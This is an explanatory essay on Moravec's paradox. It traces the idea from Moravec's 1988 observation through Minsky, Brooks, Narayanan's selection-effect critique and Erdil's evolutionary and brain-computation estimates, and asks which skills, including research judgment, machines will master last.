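# Moravec's Paradox, Scarce Training Data and the Skills Machines Master Last

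## What Moravec claimed and how the claim was later changed

Moravec's paradox is the observation, from the early decades of artificial intelligence, that adult reasoning tasks were easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. People still use it to forecast which kinds of work machines will take over soon and which will take longer, and they now apply it well beyond the tasks Moravec discussed.

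### The observation of 1988

Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers up to an adult's level on intelligence-test problems or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving and moving about. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage at length. It opens with Moravec recalling that in the early 1970s, some people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robots did badly because robotics attracted less intelligent people. By 1988, he thought there had been enough demonstrations to show that the tasks themselves were hard.

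Moravec explained this observation by evolution, arguing that perception and movement are ancient skills while abstract thought is recent. A reader can accept the observation and reject the explanation, and Moravec himself had explained it differently ten years earlier. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) listed seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as the tasks where computers disappointed most, and mainly blamed slow hardware. A simple filter applied to a million-pixel picture took at least 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times slower.

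Hardware has since closed most of that gap. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, estimated that the brain's processing rate is roughly that of a single modern AI chip, though with a wide margin of error. He still expected plumbing and surgery to take longer to automate than software engineering. Slow computers may well explain much of what Moravec saw in the 1970s, but they don't explain well why the lag continued after computers became much faster.

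### What he had in view

The easy side included programs that played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems, along with symbolic planners. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, still called one of these planners, STRIPS, unmatched. Researchers at SRI in California had developed it for Shakey, a wheeled robot of about 1970. Each basic action in STRIPS had a list of preconditions, which had to hold before the robot could take it, and a list of consequences. The program looked for a chain of actions in which earlier consequences satisfied later preconditions and the last action reached the goal. Shakey's most impressive task was to push a block that sat on a platform. The plan was to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and shove the block off.

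Shakey's vision worked only among clean walls and a few large smooth objects, and it needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The team carried out the famous plan only in pieces. Shakey planned better than it saw or moved partly because its makers cared about logic and left seeing and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates.

The Stanford Cart is better evidence, because that project put perception and control first from the start. A mainframe computer steered the Cart, a camera on wheels, by remote control. The Cart moved around obstacles one metre at a time, and the computer processed images for about 15 minutes before each move. Covering 20 metres took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted. By 1984 a successor robot, Neptune, could cover the same distance in under an hour.

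The disparity persisted into the next decade. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reported that Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized machines that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, as long as someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

The "reasoning" that Moravec counted as easy for machines was quite narrow. As he pointed out, the programs that did it worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared for them. In 1991 he classed some adult thinking as hard too, placing common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving alongside perception. His example was a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

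### Minsky and Brooks

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had reached a similar view through his work on a robot. He and his students spent several years writing the hundreds of small programs it needed to stack children's blocks, according to a passage that *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes. No method of seeing worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image, so the program also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

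Minsky concluded from this that, in general, "we're least aware of what our minds do best." He made the point in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He thought consciousness comes into play mainly when other mental systems start to fail, so we notice the simple processes that go wrong and miss the complicated ones that run smoothly. In another passage that organism.earth reproduces, he concludes that "we cannot trust our offhand judgments" about which of our abilities are simple. This explains why the result surprised people, but a complete account must also explain why one skill is harder to build than another.

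Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, turned the complaint into a research programme. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he recalled that early researchers had equated intelligence with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. They did not count the ability to tell a coffee cup from a chair. During the 1980s he set out to build robots with "No cognition. Just sensing and action." He made the same point about where to look for intelligence in the title of his best-known paper from the period, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990).

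### The popular form

Many people who cite the paradox today mean the broader claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a version close to this in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that are relatively easy for machines, and holding a conversation among the hardest, but none of these three is in Moravec's sentence.

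Moravec compared two groups of tasks at a particular time, and he qualified the comparison with the word "comparatively". The popular version covers every task and claims that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and vice versa. People also read it as a forecast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, that if this version were true, one could predict the next AI capabilities just by asking how hard they are for humans, and machines would automate scientific research before clothes folding. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* defends a weaker reading, that we can infer very little about how hard a task is for a computer from how easy it is for humans.

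The use of the label has also changed. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the tasks that are hard for machines. Three years later Erdil wrote that it was unsurprising for fluent chatbots to arrive before autonomous robots, since language is a recent skill in evolutionary terms. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, extends the paradox to agency and common sense, where machines remain weak despite their progress in reasoning. Because the label has covered conversation both as a hard task and as an easy one, forecasts have to rest on a theory of why some skills lag.

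### Three explanations

Moravec proposed the evolutionary explanation, and Erdil later stated it more precisely, saying that a skill is hard for machines in proportion to how long and how strongly natural selection has improved it in humans. Moravec estimated that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for about a billion years, and abstract thought for less than a hundred thousand.

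According to the data explanation, machines lag at skills that have few suitable training examples, regardless of how old the skill is. The web has an enormous amount of text but very little data on what a hand does and feels as it grasps a cup. That difference alone could explain why chatbots are ahead of household robots.

According to the feedback explanation, machines lag where nobody can score attempts quickly, cheaply and reliably. Narayanan suggests this may be why law differs from chess, since a program can play millions of games and get an immediate result from each, while no one can grade millions of legal arguments that way.

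These explanations can be combined. Erdil considers both a skill's age and the available data, and expects early automation where the skill has faced little evolutionary selection and machines can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. But the explanations differ on particular skills, and understanding where requires a rough idea of how current systems learn.

### Learning from records and from scored attempts

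A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists of a huge set of numbers, its parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to choose the next word. Gurevich and Blass describe the operation as a loop. The program takes the text so far, picks one more word, appends it and starts again. (Strictly, it picks a token, which is often only a piece of a word.)

Developers first set the parameters by pretraining, which means training on recorded examples. They feed in a stretch of existing text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the parameters slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Each adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, while a probability of 0.8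 gives a penalty of 0.22, so lowering the penalty makes the model better at predicting what people wrote.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of these methods, estimated the amount of text at about ten trillion tokens in an interview that Gurevich and Blass quote. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A model can learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of skill from this text, but it has nothing to predict where people did something and left no record of it.

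The other method is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Moravec sketched a simple version in 1991 for a future household robot. At each step of a recipe the robot has alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a weight. When the robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet, a "pain" program lowers the weights of its recent choices. When it finishes a task efficiently, a "pleasure" program raises them. After enough collisions, the robot switches hands without being told to. Moravec also wanted the robot to rehearse in a simulated kitchen, where it could make mistakes many times before it cooked anything.

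Developers now do something similar with language models. A model writes many candidate solutions to a programming problem, each one is run against a set of tests, and training adjusts the parameters to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. The procedure that scores the attempts is called a verifier. Unit tests are verifiers for code, a proof checker is one for formal mathematics, and the rules of chess determine who has won. A verifier lets a model go beyond what people have written, because a good attempt need not resemble anything a person has done before. Where no verifier exists, developers have to rely on human graders or other models, which can be slow, expensive or wrong.

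The data explanation is mostly about what pretraining lacks, and the feedback explanation is mostly about what reinforcement learning lacks. The evolutionary explanation is instead about the level of human skill a machine has to match, and how much evolution refined that skill.

### Research judgment

These explanations disagree most usefully about research judgment, which researchers also call research taste. It is the skill of deciding which problems and experiments are worth doing, which results to trust and when to give up an approach.

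Suppose a researcher has spent four months on a new way of training image classifiers. It usually performs slightly worse than the standard method, although one run in five did better. She must decide whether to spend three more months on it. Her code may have a bug, or the one good run may have been luck. She may remember another method that looked just as bad until somebody found the right settings. She will probably never write down why she chose as she did, and if she stops, nobody will find out what three more months of work would have produced.

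Moravec's sentence doesn't settle a case like hers. Her decision is certainly adult reasoning, but it is very different from checkers, where the rules fix every legal move, and it depends on the kind of intuitive problem solving that he counted as hard. Later writers have taken more definite positions. Erdil expected machines to automate the abstract reasoning parts of scientific research, including AI research, relatively early. He saw the shortage of good data as the only obstacle, and one that could be overcome. Narayanan considers reasoning that could replace human experts in scientific research still very much unsolved, and he suspects that missing verifiers and the limits of available knowledge are part of the reason.

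The two explanations cannot both be right about the same skill for long. Which one better fits the skills machines have already acquired, and does it imply that research judgment will be among the next skills they master or among the last?

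## Whether the pattern holds across all tasks

All three explanations assume the pattern exists. Arvind Narayanan disputes this in his January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology. He points out that researchers and popular talks often repeat the paradox as fact, but that nobody has tested it on a sample of tasks. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a set is for people and for machines, then plotting one against the other. If the popular version were right, the points would slope downwards. The problem is deciding which tasks to include.

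### Four groups of tasks

Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups by how hard they are for people and for machines. Some are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these every day, and they get little attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. These also get little attention, because there is almost no progress to report.

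The two mixed groups get far more attention. Soccer, his example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, attracts researchers because people show that the skill is possible. Companies keep investing in web search, which is hard for people and easy for machines, because it is so useful. He argues that researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking only of problems their field finds interesting, which come mostly from these two groups. Mitchell's examples fit this description, since Go and translation come from one mixed group and conversation from the other.

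A similar filter affects benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmark designers often select tasks that current models struggle with compared to humans. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were both filtered against the best language models of the time, so problems that were easy for those models were likely to be removed.

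Some of Narayanan's examples are debatable. Soccer takes years to learn well, and a web search done by hand would be more tedious than difficult. But his argument holds without these examples as long as many tasks are easy for both people and machines, many others are hard for both, and people rarely think of either group when they discuss the paradox.

### The selection effect in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for machines. Suppose also that people discuss every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only 20 tasks that are easy for both and 20 that are hard for both.

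| Group | All tasks | Tasks people discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 400 | 20 |
| Hard for both | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Correlation | +0.6 | −0.67 |

A correlation runs from −1 to +1. In this example, half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, so the correlation equals the share of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for only one. Across all 1,000 tasks, that is 80% minus 20%, or +0.6. Of the 240 tasks that people discuss, 40 are in the first group and 200 are in the second, which gives about −0.67. The difficulty of each task is the same in both columns.

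This filter can mislead a forecaster who knows only that a task is hard for people and wants to predict whether it will be easy for machines. Among the discussed tasks, 100 of the 120 that are hard for people are easy for machines, so the forecaster would say 83%. Across all tasks, the figure is 100 out of 500, or 20%. A less severe filter can also mislead, because with these numbers the correlation is negative whenever people discuss fewer than one in four of the tasks on which people and machines agree.

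However, this doesn't show that the true correlation is positive. If we start instead with 250 tasks in each group, so that the correlation is zero, and keep only one in five of the tasks where people and machines agree, the result is again −0.67. We can therefore infer very little about the correlation across all tasks from the examples people discuss, unless we know how strongly they were filtered. Narayanan hasn't measured that, and he hasn't run the test himself.

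The meaning of "all tasks" is also unclear. Adding two single-digit numbers could count as one task or as a hundred, and the choice changes how many tasks are easy for both humans and machines. Until someone fixes a list of tasks, the correlation between human and machine difficulty has no definite value.

### Memorable cases

The LessWrong essay that gave the weak reading of the paradox reaches a similar conclusion using the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, but these cases are easy to forget because they surprise nobody. A computer that plays superb chess but can't pick up the pieces is much more memorable, so such cases can seem more common than they are.

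This filter affects the results people remember, and it can operate on top of Narayanan's, which affects the problems researchers choose to work on. The essay suggests that the true correlation is close to zero, but memory bias alone can't establish that. It gives a reason to distrust the negative correlation people think they see, but it could also hide a positive correlation or exaggerate a negative one.

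### Moravec's narrower claim

The selection argument weakens Moravec's original comparison much less. That comparison covered only two families of skill, so it can be true whatever the correlation across all tasks. Examples from outside those families, such as tic-tac-toe and stock prices, are irrelevant to it.

The choice of tasks within each family could still introduce selection bias. Checkers is relatively easy for machines, and a harder adult reasoning task might have given a different answer. One way to guard against this is to take the list of skills from a field with no stake in AI.

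Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) came close to doing so in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They arranged 12 abilities from developmental psychology by the stage of childhood at which they appear. An early one is knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and a later one is working out how a mechanism will move. The researchers wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos. In one kind, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to identify where the ball is.

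Researchers tested 230 models that handle pictures as well as text. The models did significantly worse on the early abilities than on the later ones, where they sometimes matched or beat people. People scored consistently high on both. Increasing model size also improved performance less on the early abilities than on the later ones, and in some cases didn't improve it at all.

This supports Moravec's claim about early skills, with some limits. The models answered questions and didn't have to move anything. The later abilities included using tools and understanding what other people want, which are very different from checkers. People did well throughout, so the results don't show how models compare with people on tasks that people find hard. The study covers only models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show whether the gap still exists.

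### Erdil's reply

Erdil accepts that how hard a task is for humans is at best a weak guide to how hard it is for machines, but he thinks the two are related. He argues that brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles, so we would naively expect them to struggle with the same things. In his view, natural selection obscures this relationship because it has made humans exceptionally good at a few old and valuable skills. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

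Erdil also thinks our sense of difficulty is unreliable because we judge how hard a task is partly by how far the best people are ahead of the median person. Almost everyone can walk competently, so walking seems easy, while chess seems hard because grandmasters are far better than ordinary players.

This reply is harder to test than Moravec's claim, because almost any overall correlation is compatible with a positive relationship hidden by another factor, unless that factor can be measured independently. Erdil suggests measuring it by the gap between the median and the best performers after equal training time, though he says this doesn't always work well.

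### Difficulty within one kind of task

A few studies have measured difficulty for both people and machines within a single kind of task. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, used 170 software-related tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, took people seconds, and the longest took many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They then ran models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks.

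Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

Studies of puzzles and code have found weaker links between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 human solvers for each of the *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. The rank correlation, which compares the order of difficulty for people with the order for a model, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on code deliberately made hard to read, and found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models but no alignment for other types of model.

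In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relationship between human difficulty and model performance when models marked short written answers. But it measured human difficulty by disagreement between human markers, which can come from a vague marking scheme.

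None of these studies found the reversal that the popular version of the paradox predicts. The link may look strongest for software partly because the software tasks range in length from three seconds to eight hours, and a trend is easier to see across that range than among puzzles of one type.

These results don't contradict Moravec, because the tasks that are harder for people can also be harder for machines within each family of skills, even if the pattern reverses between families. In another invented example, difficulty is scored from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). Three checkers problems score 6, 7 and 8 for people and 1, 2 and 3 for machines. Three grasping problems score 1, 2 and 3 for people and 6, 7 and 8 for machines. The correlation is +1 within each family but about −0.81 across all six problems. A forecaster can therefore learn something about two software tasks from how long people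 take to do each one, but has to know what separates the families to compare software with plumbing.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list of tasks fixed before anyone looked at the results. One candidate is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes over 19,000 tasks across more than 900 occupations. AI researchers didn't choose its contents. But it leaves out things nobody is paid to do, including most of what a one-year-old does, so a test would have to add those by a stated rule.

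*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) has already applied the paradox to this list. Three language models rated each task on four traits: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering jobs ranked as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. Schaal considers this consistent with the paradox, but the ratings measure traits that the theory already treats as important, and the study didn't test how well machines did any of the tasks.

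The test would also need a measure of how difficult each task is for people. One option is the time a task takes, but that depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Another option is the share of people who succeed after a given amount of training.

Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the pattern holds across all tasks. One argued that walking and talking seem easy only because we have forgotten the years we spent learning them. Another replied that "easy" means most people succeed if they put in the effort, and compared running with chess. A typical 30-year-old might walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time, but wouldn't beat the best chess players even with 4.5 times as long to think.

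Deciding how hard a task is for machines requires similar choices. A short program plays perfect tic-tac-toe, but a general chatbot may not, so anyone testing the pattern has to decide whether any program counts or only a single general system. They also have to set a budget and a date. The date matters because recognising objects in photographs would have moved from hard to easy after the advances of about 2012.

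Researchers also have to measure difficulty for people and for models separately. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to predict how long a task takes people from how well models do on it, which could save a lot of expensive timing. Using it here would be circular, because it assumes the relationship being tested. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) found that earlier studies hadn't measured difficulty consistently for humans and AI, and proposed an experiment to measure it consistently for individual examples.

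Finally, someone who hasn't seen the results should sort the tasks into families, and the analysis should report the correlation within families as well as the differences between them. A clear negative correlation over the whole list would support the popular version. A correlation near zero would fit the LessWrong essay, but it would also fit Erdil's view if the correlation were positive among skills that natural selection has shaped to a similar degree. Moravec's claim would fail only if machines were no worse at early perception and movement than at the adult reasoning tasks he named.

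## The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's claim about early skills holds up despite the doubts about the popular version. He explains it in a passage of *Mind Children* that Narayanan reprints in his essay for AI as Normal Technology. According to Moravec, the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain a billion years of experience about the world and how to survive in it. He calls abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and says people haven't mastered it yet.

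### From age to difficulty

The argument starts from the fact that natural selection preserves small improvements. These add up over time, so animals alive today should be extremely good at skills that animals have depended on for hundreds of millions of years. People are probably still quite bad at skills that appeared recently. Since engineers judge machines against people, a robot has to match a very refined system to see as well as a person, while a checkers program has a much lower standard to meet. Machines should therefore reach the human level at checkers before they reach it at seeing, even if seeing isn't inherently harder.

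Moravec thought people do recent tasks badly because they have to use abilities that evolved for something else. His undated essay *Ripples and Puddles* describes a clerk adding numbers, who reads digits much as our ancestors identified berries and mushrooms, and handles a pencil as they handled hunting sticks. Much of the clerk's effort goes into ignoring distractions, such as the smell of the ink and the noise down the hall. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator had no distractions to ignore, so it could add better and faster with a few cogwheels.

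In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated how much capacity this wastes. A person doing longhand arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it could do a trillion a second, about a million times as many as an early computer. On this view, early computers seemed powerful because people compared them with humans at arithmetic, which the brain does very inefficiently.

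The evolutionary argument began as a case for building robots that move. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, pointed out that nearly all natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers wanted are large, mobile animals. He suggested a reason in *Mobile Robots* (1984). An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can take it over a cliff, so natural selection acts strongly on how well it perceives and reacts. The same paper describes early attempts to make a computer find and grasp a block, which worked only sometimes even though they used more powerful computers and larger programs than chess, geometry and calculus had needed.

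### How much computing vision needs

Moravec also tried to measure how far machines were behind. The calculation in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take

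1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

Moravec estimated that the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. The computers available to most AI researchers between 1960 and 1990 ran about a million a second.

Moravec compared this estimate with the performance of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 trillion ordinary instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so he took the close match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction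 a second.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others questioned these estimates. Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually optimised and regular, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. His own estimate, based on the signals passing between small groups of neurons in the cortex, was 100 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical. Because vision is so important, and the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most brain tissue. That would make his figure for the brain too high, though he thought it could also be too low for other reasons. If he was right about evolution, an old and valuable organ like the retina is a poor sample to scale up from.

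The estimates have varied with the method. Moravec (2004) lists his own in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The table adds Sandberg's and one that Erdil based on the number of connections between neurons.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
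| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of cortical neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Erdil, 2024 | Firings of individual connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |

Every figure in the table is at least a million times what a typical AI computer could do in 1988, which explains why robots of that time saw badly. But the figures don't show that evolution was the reason, since vision might need more computing simply because there is more data to process, however long animals have been doing it. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data a second, while a checkers position fits in a few bytes.

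Hanson also saw a problem with Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, which were chess and the recognition of images, speech and handwriting. He said many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing speed was the obvious limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the knowledge in their programs, and faster computers might not help with those. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and takes "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as enormous computing power. If so, it matters whether people inherit that knowledge or have to learn it.

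### What the genome can hold

In his December 2024 essay, Erdil argues that people can't inherit most of the information in their brain's connections. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Storing the strength of each synapse in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and so taking two bits to record, for a total of about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The brain's connections would need more than 100,000 times as much space, and people share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no brain.

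The genome therefore can't contain a list of connection strengths, even in a highly compressed form. Erdil concludes that it can only specify general features, such as the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. A person has to learn the rest during their life. Natural selection has acted more like a search for good ways to design and train a neural network than like the training itself.

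Moravec had noticed the same mismatch by 1998. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its roughly hundred thousand neurons. Humans have a million times as many neurons but a genome of only a few billion bits, so he thought the human brain must start out mostly as regular structure that learning then shapes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the brain contains a billion years of experience, if we take that statement literally.

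The difference matters for forecasting because if people inherited detailed knowledge of how to see and grasp, engineers would somehow have to reproduce all of it. But if people mainly inherit a very good way of learning these skills, a machine that learns less efficiently might still catch up with more examples or more computing.

The genome argument rules out inheriting the full contents of an adult brain, but people may still inherit considerably more than a general ability to learn. A short set of rules can generate a large and useful pattern of connections without listing each one, and 750 megabytes, though tiny compared with 100 terabytes, would be a very long computer program. Foals walk within hours of birth, which leaves them very little time to learn how.

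### A lifetime of training

Erdil next estimates how much computing a brain uses as it learns. He assumes that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing is roughly equivalent to one multiplication and addition in an artificial network. With 100 trillion synapses, that gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the total is

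10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) uses the middle of this range, 10²⁴, and says developers began training leading AI systems with more computation than that about two years earlier.

Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing, data and algorithms. By his account, leading AI systems already used at least as much computing as the brain and far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they should have been superhuman at every task, and they weren't. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, though not for all. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do.

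This reasoning works by elimination, so it depends on machines having enough data. Erdil says that for most tasks they can get as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. That is clearly true of text but much less clearly true of handling objects, where a child gets years of touch and movement that nobody records. If a robot has had less data than a child, that shortage might explain its clumsiness without any difference in algorithms.

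In the 1970s, researchers were already arguing about whether AI was limited by hardware or ideas. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under McCarthy's initials, expresses doubt that current ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec was right that the computers of the time were far too slow. But if Erdil is right that computing power is now sufficient and the algorithms still aren't, McCarthy was also right that AI needed more than faster computers.

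Erdil also tried to estimate how hard the missing algorithm would be to find. Physical limits on useful computation suggest that evolution's search used less than 10⁴⁵ operations. He guesses that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. He then assumes that they are equally likely to find the algorithm during each further tenfold increase, up to 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the last 15 steps, which gives about a 20% chance, and he halves that to allow for errors in the model. He considers this 10% too low as a forecast for human-level AI, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The main weakness is the assumption that each step is equally likely, because there is little evidence for any particular distribution across so wide a range.

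### Old and under strong selection

The brain's advantage should be largest in the skills that natural selection has improved most. Erdil says such a skill has to be old, and doing it better has to have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction.

A skill's age matters because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which helps bacteria enormously in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to become common. At 25 years a generation, 300 human generations would take 7,500 years. The 100,000 years that Moravec allowed for abstract thought amount to about 4,000 generations, enough for some useful changes to spread but very few compared with the history of vision. Selection has had even less time to act on skill at chess and algebra, which are much more recent.

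The second condition excludes skills that animals have had for a long time without gaining much from doing them better. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, so Erdil's version agrees with Moravec's on the original cases.

Both versions assume that there was room for improvement. If evolution had found the best possible way of seeing early on, hundreds of millions more years would have made no difference. Erdil acknowledges this. He thinks there was room because AI systems still do poorly at some of these tasks, though he says this isn't decisive. His reasoning is also partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain why machines do poorly.

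### The gap between typical and best performers

Nobody can directly observe how strongly selection acted on a skill over millions of years, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it today. Where selection has been strong for a long time, people should perform at similar levels. He says we wouldn't expect genetic differences to make some people's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as other people's, but they could easily make some people ten times as productive at mathematical research. His proxy is the gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training. A wide gap suggests that evolution has optimised the skill very little, so machines should master it earlier.

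Walking seems to fit Erdil's account. Nearly everyone learns to do it well, and the best walkers aren't many times faster than the rest. The marathon comparison from the Effective Altruism Forum, in which an ordinary person takes about 4.5 times as long as the record, probably overstates the gap. It compares an untrained person who walks for nine hours with a professional who has trained for years and runs the distance in about two. With equal training the ratio would be smaller, as Erdil would predict.

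Chess seems to fit too, because most people would never play like a grandmaster however much they practised. But it's hard to compare the gap between ordinary people and the best in chess with the same gap in walking. If we count who wins, an ordinary person loses to the best in both. The forum reply compared the two by giving the ordinary person extra time. That lets a slow walker finish the same distance, but a weak chess player may spend it examining the wrong moves. Chess may well have the wider gap, but how much wider depends on the measure, and Erdil gives no data for either skill.

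Gymnastics is harder to reconcile with the proxy. A reader of Erdil's essay on the forum pointed out that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however hard they trained. The proxy therefore implies that evolution has done little to optimise gymnastics and that machines should learn it early. Yet a gymnast relies on balance, vision and fine control of the body, which are among our oldest skills. Another reader replied that the proxy covers only activities people have done for a long time, such as walking and running, which excludes most gymnastics and basketball.

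The reply keeps the proxy usable but makes it less useful. The proxy was meant to measure how much evolution had shaped a skill, and now we need to know part of the answer before we can apply it. It might work better to treat gymnastics as a combination of balance, an old ability that everyone has, and unusual routines that few people can master. The routines could account for most of the gap between people, while balance could still be the difficult part for a machine.

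The same problem affects ordinary jobs. Erdil expects surgery to resist automation because it demands dexterity, but he doesn't claim that surgeons all perform at a similar level. If some surgeons are far better than others with the same training, the proxy would predict early automation, contrary to his two conditions.

A narrow gap in skill between people can also be misleading. Most adults play tic-tac-toe about as well as anyone can, because the game is too simple to allow large differences. That is not evidence about evolution, and the game is trivial to program. Erdil describes the proxy as only one signal among many. These cases suggest using it only for a single basic skill in which performance can vary widely, and very few jobs consist of one such skill.

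### Communication and conversation

Erdil raises communication as an objection to Moravec's version. Basic communication is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. If age alone made a skill hard for machines, communication should have been hard for them.

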